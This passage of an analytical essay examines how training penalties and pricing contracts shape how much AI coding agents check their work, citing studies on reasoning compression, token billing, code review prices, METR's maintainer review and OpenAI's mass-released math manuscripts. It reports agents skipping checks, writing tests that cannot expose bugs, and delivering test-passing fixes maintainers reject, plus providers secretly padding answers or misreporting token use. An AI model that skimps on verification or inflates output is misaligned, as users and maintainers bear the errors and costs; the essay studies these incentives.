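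A length penalty can also remove nearly all visible reasoning. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that writes queries. When training rewarded only quality, the model's quality score rose from 65.5% to 73.2%, and its median reasoning grew from 52 to 62 tokens. With an added length penalty, the score at first reached 72.8% with a median of only 6 tokens. As training continued, the share of answers with visible reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%, and the score dropped to 64.8%. Someone who looked only at the early results would have thought the penalty shortened reasoning with almost no loss of quality.

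*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports a similar collapse on tasks where reasoning didn't increase the model's reward. Guessing the label scored at least as well and used far fewer tokens, so the model stopped reasoning at length.

Shortening a model's reasoning can also cause losses that accuracy scores don't measure. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, tested models after several kinds of reasoning compression and often found that they had become less safe, more prone to making things up, or less robust across languages. The losses differed between methods. A method that Zeng and colleagues designed to limit these losses still shortened reasoning by 19.3%.

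Such side effects matter because training for brevity in one domain can affect others. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026), models that learned to be brief in one domain, such as mathematics, became briefer on all tasks. The researchers compressed reasoning only on problems that the model had already mastered, which protects accuracy on those problems. But a model trained to stop rechecking familiar sums may also recheck less when it edits a company's accounts, where errors do more harm.

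### Coding agents with and without a token penalty

For an agent, a token penalty also discourages reading files and running tests. In *Doing More with Less Tokens*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B on 640 programming tasks and ran it in Claude Code. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the millions of tokens used per task. SWE-bench Multilingual extends SWE-bench to nine programming languages.

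| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original model | 32.8%, 4.5M | 20.0%, 4.0M |
| Reward for solving the task only | 37.4%, 6.8M | 22.0%, 7.6M |
| Efficiency reward without safeguards | 29.2%, 2.1M | 17.0%, 2.3M |
| OTC-GRPO, designed to reduce tool calls | 32.4%, 4.0M | 17.0%, 3.2M |
| HERO, an efficiency reward with safeguards | 40.0%, 4.5M | 24.3%, 4.5M |

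Without safeguards, training the agent to save tokens cut its token use by more than half but left it worse at fixing bugs than before the training. HERO, the researchers' own method, avoids this by ignoring efficiency on a task until more than 60% of the agent's attempts succeed, and by never ranking a short failure above a long success. It also compares successful runs only with each other, because failed runs tend to be longer for reasons other than inefficiency.

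With these safeguards, the agent solved more tasks than the one rewarded only for success, and averaged 66 turns instead of 95. Li and colleagues didn't count test runs separately, so the agent may have dropped useless steps, useful checks or both. But they report that it moved from reading code to running commands as a task went on, so it probably kept at least some of its testing.

Training that rewards only success can increase checking. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Xiaomi trained its model MiMo-V2.5 on 5,545 programming tasks. An attempt scored 1 if it passed hidden tests and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for length. Between early and late training, the number of different checks the agent ran after its last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53 per task. It also rose on tasks outside the training set, from 2.01 to 2.61 on Terminal-Bench and from 0.80 to 0.96 on SWE-bench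 Pro.

On the same task and at the same stage of training, attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often (95% interval 1.8 to 6.6). This comparison controls for task difficulty but not for how well the attempt was going. An agent with a working solution is more likely to get as far as testing it, while one that is still stuck may run out of turns first.

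### What developers document and what remains a guess

Some developers describe removing checks on purpose. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter model, explains that the model used more and more tokens on problems it could already solve. Its developers removed repetitive verification steps and circular reasoning from the model's solutions before using them as training data. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, which penalizes length less on problems that the model seldom solves. Xiaomi's report presents increased self-verification as a benefit of its training. Anthropic trains its models to check more or less depending on the effort setting.

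Removing redundant checks from training data may make a model's first answers less accurate. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions cut off after either the first or the sixth answer, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. The models trained on the longer solutions scored 4.05 points higher, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra passages expose the model to different ways of solving the same problem. If so, passages that add little as checks can still be useful for training. The models trained on the longer solutions also generated an average of 5,636 more tokens of rechecking per solution when they were used.

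None of this establishes why GPT-5.2 wrote almost no test files in the experiment described earlier. A length penalty could produce that behaviour, as could training that rewards the agent for passing hidden tests but not for writing its own. The model may also check its code in its reasoning, which outsiders can't read. A general preference for brevity seems less likely, because Codex, running GPT-5.2 at maximum effort, used far more tokens than Claude Code even when neither was allowed to test. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train the same model with and without a length penalty and count its test runs. Li and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on a small model but didn't count test runs.

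## How pricing decides who pays for a check

A test run takes the same computation whoever pays for it. On a flat subscription, the provider pays, and the customer's bill stays the same however often the agent runs tests. With usage-based billing, the customer pays for every token of the test log. The pricing plan therefore affects how many checks each side wants.

### One task under four contracts

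Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 70% of the time without checks, 80% with one check, 85% with two and 87% with three. A success is worth $20 to the buyer, and each check costs the provider $0.50. These figures and the prices in the table are invented.

The first check is worth $2.00 to the buyer, the second $1.00 and the third $0.40. Two checks are best for the buyer and provider combined, because the third costs more than $0.40.

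| Contract | Who pays for one more check | Checks the buyer wants | Checks the seller wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usage-based billing, $1.20 per check | Buyer | 1 | 3 |
| Usage-based billing at cost, $0.50 per check | Buyer | 2 | No preference |
| Flat subscription | Provider | 3 | 0 |
| $12 per success | Provider | 3 | 2 |
| Separate reviewer, $1.20 per check | Buyer | 1 | 3 |

Under usage-based billing at $1.20 per check, the buyer gets the benefit of each check and the provider earns 70 cents on it. The buyer stops after one check, because the second would cost $1.20 and bring in only $1.00. If the provider charged only its own cost, the buyer would take the second check as well. If the provider's software decides how many checks to run instead, the provider profits from every check it adds. Three checks would cost the buyer $3.60 and bring in $3.40, so the buyer would be better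 off with none.

On a flat subscription, a check earns the provider money only if better results keep customers subscribed. Suppose this lets the provider recover a fifth of the buyer's gain. The first check is worth $2 to the buyer, so it brings the provider 40 cents but costs 50, and the provider runs none. The provider would have to recover more than a quarter of the gain to run one check, and more than half to run two. The buyer pays nothing extra for checks, so would want all three. The lower default effort in Claude Code in March 2026 is consistent with this incentive, though it also shortened users' waits.

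A provider that earns $12 per success gains $1.20 from the first check, 60 cents from the second and 24 cents from the third, so it runs two. It would also run two at any other fee between $10 and $25. The buyer keeps the remaining $8 of each extra success, so it would like a third check. This contract works even if the buyer never learns how many checks the agent ran, but the two sides must agree on what counts as a success. If the buyer notices only half of the failures before paying, each check earns the provider half as much, and the provider stops after one. The provider may also turn down tasks at which it expects to fail. The main coding agents charge for access or usage, not for successes.

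Checks from a separate reviewer are priced like usage-based billing, but the seller has different interests. A reviewer that didn't write the code has no reason to hide its faults, but it does have a reason to report something so that the review seems worth the money. If one company sells both the agent and the review, it may be tempted to leave the agent less reliable, because a more reliable agent reduces demand for reviews. Competition from other agents should limit that temptation.

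This leaves out losses to anyone else. If each failure also costs other people $20, the third check is worth 80 cents in total and all three checks are worthwhile, but none of the payers in the table would choose more than two.

### When the buyer can't judge the work

The example assumes everyone knows what a check adds. A real buyer sees the cost of a check on every bill, but sees a benefit only when the check catches an error. At $1.20 per check, a buyer who thinks the first one adds 5 points instead of 10 buys none.

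Economists use the term *credence goods* for services where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways in which a seller can exploit this advantage. Applied to agents, they are:

- *Undertreatment:* the agent skips a check that the work needed.
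- *Overtreatment:* the agent runs checks that the work didn't need.
- *Overcharging:* the customer pays for tokens that the model never produced.

A flat fee rewards undertreatment, while a price per token rewards overtreatment and overcharging.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the market can prevent all three under fairly strict assumptions. Buyers have to be alike and stay with the seller who diagnoses their problem, and either the seller must be liable or buyers must be able to verify which service they received. A liable seller has to make good any inadequate service, and payment per success comes close to this. If buyers can verify the service, sellers do best to set prices that earn them the same profit on every service, because buyers can see that such a seller has no reason to recommend the wrong one. In the example, the provider would charge 50 cents per check and make its profit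 on the task itself. Under token billing, the provider's profit instead grows with every token.

Users can see from an agent's log that tests ran, but not whether the tests could have exposed a bug. In the Zstd experiment described earlier, agents tested their bit-reversal code on palindromes, and a user who only counted test runs would have seen nothing wrong.

Quality can fall short of the best level for society even when customers judge it correctly. Spence (1975) explains in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* that a seller with power over its prices chooses quality to suit the customers closest to leaving, while the best level depends on what all customers would gain.

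Suppose that checking every task more carefully costs a provider $5 a month per subscriber. Of its 100 subscribers, 40 are professionals who would pay $15 a month more for the extra checking, and 60 are hobbyists who would pay $2 more. The extra checking is worth $720 a month to the subscribers in total and costs the provider $500. If the provider raises everyone's price by $2, it loses $300 a month. If it raises everyone's price by $15, it gains $400 a month from the professionals, but the hobbyists leave. If it was making $10 a month on each hobbyist, their leaving costs it $600 a month. The provider therefore leaves the extra checking out.

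By the same reasoning, a provider can offer too much quality if the customers closest to leaving care most about it. The provider can avoid the problem by selling the extra checking only to the professionals, which would earn it $400. This is one reason to offer effort settings and higher-priced plans.

### Sellers who gain from too much reasoning

Recent papers on the market for language models mostly study the opposite problem, in which customers pay for computation they don't need. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) analyses a market in which providers decide how much computation to spend on each query. In one example, a provider can run its model with little reasoning or a lot. The example assumes that the provider charges 25% more than its costs and that the user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. The prices and gains below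 follow from those assumptions.

| | Little reasoning | A lot of reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Provider's cost | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
| Provider's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |
| User's gain after paying | $1.09 | $0.55 |
| Combined gain | $1.15 | $0.80 |

The user would gain 38 cents from the only competitor's best offer, so the user stays with this provider whether or not it uses a lot of reasoning. The provider chooses to do so because that quadruples its profit, although it halves the user's gain.

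In the model, when users always pick the best offer, the leading provider keeps adding computation as long as its offer still beats the best one its competitors could make. A close competitor therefore leaves it little room to waste computation. In simulations based on small open models, the market was up to 19% less efficient than the best possible outcome. That figure depends on the assumed profit margin and the dollar value the researchers gave to accuracy. Users in the model also can't choose the amount of computation, whereas real customers can lower the effort setting or cap their spending.

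Artola Velasco and colleagues propose an auction in which each provider offers a quality and a price. The user takes the best offer and pays the winner the value of its quality, minus what the user would have gained from the second-best offer. In the invented example above, each check would raise the winner's payment by the check's full value to the user, so the winner would run two checks. The platform must be able to measure quality, which is easier for mathematics problems than for a change to a company's accounting software.

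A platform can also pay for quality by setting a minimum. In *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026) design a platform that grades providers' answers and gradually learns which providers meet a user's standard on average. It sends nearly all queries to the cheapest of these providers and pays it roughly what the second cheapest would cost. In experiments, the chosen provider's margin ranged from 10% to 71% depending on the task and the standard, which suggests that a single price per token fits many tasks badly. But the payment doesn't rise with quality above the minimum. If the standard were 80%, the provider in the example would run only one check, even though a second is worth twice its cost.

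The incentive to sell more tokens can also lead providers to be dishonest. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that a provider can profit by misreporting how many tokens the model used, and that users can't prove it. They recommend charging by the character, which makes the visible part of a bill easy to check but doesn't help with reasoning that the provider keeps hidden.

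A provider can also make the model write more. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests five ways of doing this secretly, including a hidden instruction to give more detail. Each made answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points.

They then looked for padding in 15 commercial services by sending each question twice, once with an added prompt for a longer answer. The added prompt lengthens a normal answer much more than a padded one, and answers from seven of the services grew only a little. This doesn't establish intent, because an undisclosed instruction meant to make answers more thorough could produce the same result. The test covered only answers to single questions, not the checks that agents run.

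Some research supports the concern that providers will do too little. *Test-Time Compute Games* cites Saig and colleagues (2024) and Cai and colleagues (2025) on providers that secretly serve a cheaper model than the customer ordered.

Anthropic's default settings give little support to either prediction. If the company padded the work of customers who pay by the token and cut it for subscribers, default effort would be higher in the API than in Claude Code, which many people use on a subscription. Four of the six models in the earlier table have the same default in both. Of the other two, one has a higher default in the API and the other has a higher default in Claude Code. A provider that is short of computing capacity also has little to gain from padding, since it can sell the same tokens to another customer.

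### How the main coding agents charge

Most individual users pay for a subscription with usage limits. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan* lists Pro at $20 a month. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* lists Max at $100 a month, with five times as much usage as Pro every five hours and every week. Ultra has ten times Pro's weekly limit, according to Anthropic's November 2026 plan comparison. Pro subscribers must buy usage credits to use the more expensive Fable models, while Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half of their weekly limit on them.

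Codex comes with every ChatGPT plan. The software vendor Morph reported in October that the $20 Plus plan allowed 15 to 160 messages to GPT-6.1 Sol every five hours. The range is wide because one message can start a small edit or a long task. Eligible subscribers who reach the limit can buy credits to continue, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*.

Cursor and GitHub Copilot have moved in a similar direction. In 2025, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced that its Pro plan would limit computation instead of requests and include at least $20 of model use a month at API prices. AI Coding Pricing, citing GitHub's documentation, reported that GitHub would replace premium requests with AI Credits on individual Copilot plans on June 1, 2026.

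Every check an agent makes uses up some of the user's allowance if the limit is on computation, but not if the limit is on requests and the agent does the check within the same request as the work.

These plans combine several of the contracts in the example. Below the limit, a check costs the user nothing. Once the user reaches the limit, a check takes the place of other work, and a user who buys credits pays for the check by the token.

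Suppose an allowance covers $50 of computing a week at the provider's cost, and each task takes $2 of work. With the success rates and check costs from the example, a user can run 25 tasks without checks and get 17.5 successes, or run 20 tasks with one check each and get 16. The provider spends $50 either way, so it has less reason to skimp on checks, but the user now has a reason to skip them. Checking would increase the number of successes only if the work cost more than $3.50 per task. This applies only to a user who always has more tasks waiting and for whom a failure does no harm beyond the wasted task. With a larger allowance, the user is less likely to have to choose between checking tasks and running more of them.

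Whether a check runs also depends on how a limit is applied. If a subscriber reaches a limit while Codex is working, the agent can continue with that turn, subject to OpenAI's rules on fair use, so a test run at the end of the task is likely to go ahead. A May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* also listed 20 to 50 code reviews every five hours for Plus subscribers, separate from the allowances for messages and cloud tasks. A separate allowance protects reviews in the same way as the reserve described earlier.

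OpenAI doesn't count one kind of check, *auto-review*, towards a plan's limits. In auto-review, a separate reviewer examines actions for which Codex would otherwise need the user's approval. It checks whether an action is safe to take, not whether the code is correct.

Large organisations often pay by the token. Under OpenAI's price list for enterprise customers, higher reasoning effort doesn't change a model's price per token, though it can change how many tokens the model uses. In chat, the Medium, High and Extra High levels of GPT-6 all cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Choosing GPT-6 Pro switches to the larger GPT-6 Astra, which costs $10 and $50. A customer who wants the most careful answer therefore pays five times as much per token, and may also pay for more tokens.

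Some customers pay a margin to both the model developer and the company that sells the agent. Pike, who described his startup's spending on coding agents, writes that Cursor adds a markup to the model developers' API prices for agents that run in the cloud. In the example, the buyer would run no checks if a second markup raised the price of a check from $1.20 to more than $2.00.

### What a separate review costs

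Anthropic launched Code Review, the multi-agent reviewer described earlier, on March 9, 2026. Reviews cost $15 to $25 on average at launch, and Anthropic's *Code Review* still gave that range in late October. The company charges by token usage and bills reviews separately from the subscription. Customers can have the software review each pull request once, again after every push (an upload of new changes), or only when someone asks.

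A $20 review costs more than a hundred times as much as the full test run priced earlier. In the leap-year example, the strong check was worth at most $5.95, so a review that did no better would lose money. With the other values unchanged, the review would be worthwhile only if a wrong fix cost at least about $160, instead of $50. If the review caught 90% of errors instead of 60%, a wrong fix would still have to cost about $110.

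AI World quotes Anthropic as telling VentureBeat that "the cost of a shipped bug dwarfs $20 per review". That is often true, but the comparison leaves out how rarely a review may prevent such a bug. If one review in 20 does, the bug has to cost more than $400 for the reviews to save money.

AI World also argues that the $20 price shows how far flat subscriptions fell short of the real cost of the work. That may be right, but the price includes whatever profit Anthropic makes, so it isn't a direct measure of cost. A flat plan can also cover its costs if light users subsidize heavy ones.

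Anthropic runs the system on nearly all its own pull requests. Because it pays only what the computation costs, this is weaker evidence than it seems that the system is worth its price to customers. In the example, a customer would buy two checks at cost but only one at $1.20. OpenAI staff described the cost of an agent's failed attempt as near zero, and Pike similarly replies that employees of AI developers don't have to pay for their tokens.

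A company can set a monthly spending cap for Code Review. Once spending reaches the cap, the software skips further reviews and leaves a comment on the pull request. Reviews don't block merges by default, so developers can merge unreviewed changes as easily as reviewed ones. A team with a fixed budget may therefore have every change reviewed early in the month and none at the end, regardless of risk. Requesting reviews by hand avoids this, but somebody has to judge which changes need one.

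Anthropic also offers a deeper review called *ultrareview*, which developers start from Claude Code. The first three are free on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans, and later ones typically cost $5 to $25. Claude can start an ordinary local review by itself, but it never starts an ultrareview. In an interactive session, the program first shows the user an estimated price and asks for confirmation. These rules protect customers from paying for reviews they don't need, but they also prevent an agent working alone from ordering a deep review that would be worth the money.

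Other sellers charge a flat price. In *Anthropic Claude Code Review*, Sood, who works for CodeAnt AI, advertises the company's unlimited reviews at $24 per user a month, about what Anthropic charges for a single review. Like the subscription provider in the example, CodeAnt has a reason to limit what it spends on each review, and a buyer can't easily tell whether its reviews are as thorough as Anthropic's.

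Cursor, by contrast, is replacing the $40 seats for its reviewer, Bugbot, with usage-based pricing, according to Codacy's *AI code review · billing model comparison* (2026). The change takes effect at each customer's first renewal after June 8, 2026, so some customers with annual contracts may keep the old price into 2027. Codacy, which sells a competing product, also reports that three of the five vendors it compared changed their billing between April and June. It says Copilot bills reviews on two separate meters, which makes the cost of a single review impossible to know in advance.

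OpenAI's enterprise customers pay ordinary token rates for code review, which runs on GPT-5.3-Codex. This model is older than the ones that now write most of the code in Codex, but using it saves little money compared with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. A review that read 100,000 tokens and wrote 5,000 would cost about 25 cents with either model, and $1.25 with GPT-6 Astra. All three costs are far below Anthropic's average for a review, presumably because Anthropic's review uses several agents.

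### What companies cut when tokens cost too much

Companies that pay by the token have a reason to save on inference, and checks are an obvious thing to cut. In TechRadar's *Beware the token trap*, Pieter Danhieux, who runs the security company Secure Code Warrior, warns that such savings can increase security risks. He mainly worries about companies choosing cheaper models, and he recommends keeping the expensive ones for critical tasks. The article is an opinion piece by someone who sells security products, and it describes no company where such savings led to harm.

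Pike says his startup was spending $10,000 a week on coding agents, enough to hire a good engineer, and his co-founder was shipping 30 pull requests a day. He says they cut the spending sharply within a couple of days and kept most of their speed.

Cursor cut back on checking, among other things. Its cloud agents had been uploading unfinished work to GitHub about ten times as often as sessions led by a person, which greatly increased runs on the test server and guardrail checks by language models.

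These cuts probably did little harm, since most of the extra checks were on work the agents were still changing. But Pike doesn't report how many bugs reached users before and after the cuts, and one small company can't show what larger ones do.

At the startup's rate of 30 pull requests a day, a separate $20 review of each would cost $3,000 in a five-day week. If the agents pushed each change several times and the company paid for a review after every push, the reviews alone could cost more than its former budget.

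Pike also recommends running checks earlier. An agent that runs a linter, a program that finds simple mistakes in code, can fix those mistakes before it uploads anything. Otherwise it has to wait for the test server to reject the change, then read the server's logs to find the same mistakes.

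## Who pays for missed errors, and whether cheaper inference brings more checking

When an agent skips a check and delivers an error, the loss often falls on someone who had no say in how much the agent checked, such as a volunteer who reviews its change. Whether agents check too little therefore depends on whose losses are counted.

### Three meanings of "too little"

- *The buyer's standard.* Agents check too little if a buyer who knew what each check adds would pay for more of them at the current price.
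- *The joint standard.* Agents check too little if one more check would be worth more to the buyer than it costs the provider to run. The price doesn't matter here, because it only moves money from one to the other.
- *The social standard.* Agents check too little if one more check would save everyone affected, including people outside the contract, more than it costs to run.

In the pricing example, if each check costs $1.20 and each failure costs other people a further $20, these standards require one, two and three checks, respectively.

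Unlike the joint standard, the buyer's standard is of little use for flat subscriptions, because a subscriber below the usage limit wants every check that helps at all, even one that costs the provider 50 cents and saves the subscriber one cent.

| Standard | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| Buyer's | How often the work is wrong, how many errors a check catches, how many of those the agent repairs, and what an error costs the buyer. Ideally also whether customers who learn these figures choose more checking |
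| Joint | The same figures, plus the provider's own cost of running a check, which list prices don't reveal |
| Social | All of these, plus the time and money that errors cost reviewers, maintainers and users |

Luo and colleagues measured detection and repair rates on a benchmark, which covers part of the first row. The most direct way to test the social standard would be to randomly assign agents to check more or less on real projects, then follow each change for months and count review hours, reversals and bugs that reached users.

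### Fixes that pass the tests but not the reviewer

Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, bear some of the burden of errors that tests miss. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research group METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects to review 296 pull requests by AI agents. The agents had worked on 95 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. They used five models, the latest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models have since overtaken all five. METR's main analysis covers fixes that had passed the benchmark's hidden tests, and counts every other fix as a rejection.

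METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68 to adjust for this strictness.

The maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points lower than the pass rate on the hidden tests, or 24 points lower after that adjustment. Together, these gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' fixes passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. A maintainer would therefore read about 2.5 test-passing fixes by agents for each one worth merging, compared with 1.5 fixes by people.

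The comparison with people isn't fair, because the human fixes had already been through review when the projects merged them, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good fix by an agent as one by a person. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made their standard more lenient than usual.

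The maintainers recorded how long each review took, but METR doesn't report the times, so the study measures how many reviews were wasted, not how many hours. In early 2025, METR had found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, and it says the new result makes that slowdown slightly less surprising.

### Which of these errors the agent could have caught

METR sorted the rejections into three main groups, and more self-checking would probably help with some more than others.

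*Code quality* covers problems such as verbose code and ignoring the project's conventions. An agent could catch many of these by running the project's linter and comparing its draft with neighbouring files, both of which take little compute. It can't easily predict a particular maintainer's taste. Claude Opus 4 was hardly more likely than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to produce a mergeable fix, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality.

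The fixes in the second group break other code. They had passed the hidden tests, so running the same tests again would have found nothing. A reviewer that reads the code calling the changed function has a better chance of catching the problem, which fits OpenAI's experience that its reviewer did better with access to the whole project.

The remaining fixes have faults in their *core functionality*, meaning they don't properly solve the reported problem. An agent that misunderstood the report will probably write tests that repeat the misunderstanding. A separate evaluator that reads the report itself might notice the mistake, but METR didn't try one.

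Even a weak check could be worthwhile if we count the maintainer's time. Suppose a review takes 15 minutes of a maintainer's time, worth $60 an hour, and 42% of fixes that pass the tests aren't good enough to merge, as METR's adjusted figures imply. A 25-cent review by a second agent that stops or repairs one in ten of the bad fixes would save the maintainer 63 cents per fix on average. But the contributor pays for that review, and the maintainer, who benefits, isn't part of the contract. If the contributor cares only about getting a fix merged, the check may look like a waste of money.

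### 722 mathematics manuscripts

A much larger case came in mathematics on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) adds that 14 others needed repairs, which it calls normal for research mathematics.

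Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, the proof-checking language. None of the three withdrawn papers did. Lean rejects a step that fails because of a wrong sign, so a complete formal proof would have exposed the mistake before anyone built on it.

With a formal proof, people only have to confirm that the statement in the code matches the one in the paper. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This error would do little harm, because Lean would never accept a proof of the statement. An error that made the statement easier to prove than the real theorem would be worse, because Lean would accept a proof of the wrong statement.

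Of the 290 results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. In one of these papers, the main result is a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the code's main theorem is only a corollary from the paper.

### What formal checking costs, and who does the rest

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computation behind an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues estimate that this costs between $100 and $1,000, though they stress that the figure is rough.

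OpenAI doesn't give the cost of the Lean proofs. For an earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, Huxiu's *AI平均3小时完成一个数学证明，科研进入大通胀时代？* (2026) reports about 88 hours to find the proof and 17 more to formalise it. If formalising always added a fifth to the cost, it would add $20 to $200 for an average result, which is cheap compared with a week of a mathematician's time. But these figures are elapsed time, and many agents shared the search, so formalising may add a much larger share to the cost of a proof that one agent found in an afternoon.

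Some of the burden falls on the people who check the code. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and the computer of the mathematician who writes Xena ran out of memory trying to compile it. Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The statement of a theorem can also be hard to read. In a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the same mathematician knew of nobody who had carefully checked the ones for the most unusual groups.

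Checking one's own paper is much easier. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to confirm later that AI had formalised his papers correctly. He and a collaborator had two joint papers in Lean within a month. As the author, he already knew exactly what the theorems were supposed to state.

Checking the papers without Lean proofs is left to whichever mathematicians decide to read them. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to the release for this reason in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They argue that people have limited attention, and that posting hundreds of dense proofs at once guarantees that readers can't separate the good from the bad.

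That is a good argument against releasing unchecked proofs in bulk, but a weaker one against releasing formally checked ones, because a mathematician can rely on a Lean proof after reading only the statement and its definitions. DeMillo and Lipton would answer that the purpose of a proof is understanding, which a compiler doesn't provide. That may be true, but more checking by the agent wouldn't change it.

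Formalising everything in a hurry has problems of its own. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Lean experts Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a coordinated effort but warn that a poor one would waste resources at best and more likely do lasting damage.

OpenAI has promised to add formal proofs as it obtains them and to fund workshops on major results by AI, so it is paying for part of the remaining work. Whether it should have waited should be judged by the social standard. Waiting would have spared readers some false leads but delayed hundreds of correct results. Within the first few days, withdrawals and repairs affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. The share with faults is at least that high, because this figure counts only the faults found by then.

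### What a thirteen-fold fall in price does to a check

A check that costs too much today may soon be cheap. For the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* reports that this cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

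The cost of reaching a given score falls by 66% per quarter when a model first reaches it, but by only 32% per quarter two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the overall fall at 5- to 10-fold per year.

The table applies a 13-fold fall in inference cost to the leap-year example, in which an error costs $50 and the strong check catches 60% of errors. It shows how likely an error has to be for the check to save more than it costs on average.

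| Check | At today's price | After a 13-fold fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full test run, 14 cents | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Separate review, $20 | 95% | 9.5% |

As tokens get cheaper, a deep review goes from almost never being worth its cost to being worth it on most work of ordinary difficulty. The case for a test run hardly changes, because false alarms already cost more than the tokens.

Cheaper inference also gives the provider more reason to check. In the pricing example, the provider charging a flat subscription ran no checks because each cost it 50 cents. At 4 cents each, it would run all three.

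However, these calculations assume that a cheaper model can do the same check equally well. Roodman and Bye's measurements cover short questions with known answers, not the review of a large code change. If the newest models make subtler mistakes, finding them may require those same models, whose prices fall much less. A reader commenting on their article objects that real work also needs retries, a verifier and a person to sign it off, and expects the total cost to fall far more slowly. A human reviewer's hourly rate certainly doesn't fall 13-fold in a year, but the reader gives no data on the total cost.

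### Where the savings go

Customers as a group have spent the savings from cheaper inference. *The Price of Progress* finds that running frontier models became 3 to 18 times more expensive per year because the models were larger and reasoned more. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold per year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

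Those spending figures include training, and Anthropic also has far more customers than in 2023. They show that total use is growing faster than prices are falling, but not what the extra tokens do. A customer can use a lower price in three ways:

- *More checks* on the same work. The public SWE-bench traces contain some evidence of this, since newer models mostly ran more tests than older ones. But OpenAI's recent models were an exception, so the increase reflects how each company trained its models as much as what tokens cost.
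- *Harder tasks.* Rajasekaran's harness spent $200 on a complete program from one sentence. Such a task needs more checks in total than a small bug fix, but the share of spending that goes to checking may not rise at all.
- *More output.* OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 mathematics problems, according to Leech and colleagues, and released hundreds of papers before it had formal proofs for most of them.

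Researchers would have to give successive models the same tasks in the same harness and measure the share of tokens used for checking to find out how much of the savings from cheaper inference goes to it. The traces come close to such a comparison, but they show the number of test runs rather than tokens, and their latest models are from 2025.

Producing more output is the most worrying use of cheaper inference, because it adds work for people whose time isn't getting cheaper. Suppose a maintainer has ten hours a week to review pull requests and each takes 15 minutes, so they can review 40. If cheaper agents double the submissions to 80 and quality stays the same, the maintainer must either leave half unread or spend half as long on each. Halving the share of bad submissions wouldn't solve this, since the maintainer would still have to read all 80 to find them. Only checks that stop bad work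 before anyone submits it would shorten the queue.

### When the agent's own check is a duplicate

Extra self-checking is sometimes unnecessary because a person or another system may already do the same checks at lower cost. Many software projects automatically run their full test suite on every pull request. The test server uses no tokens, and the project pays for it whether or not the agent tested first. If the agent runs the same tests beforehand, it only finds the same errors slightly earlier.

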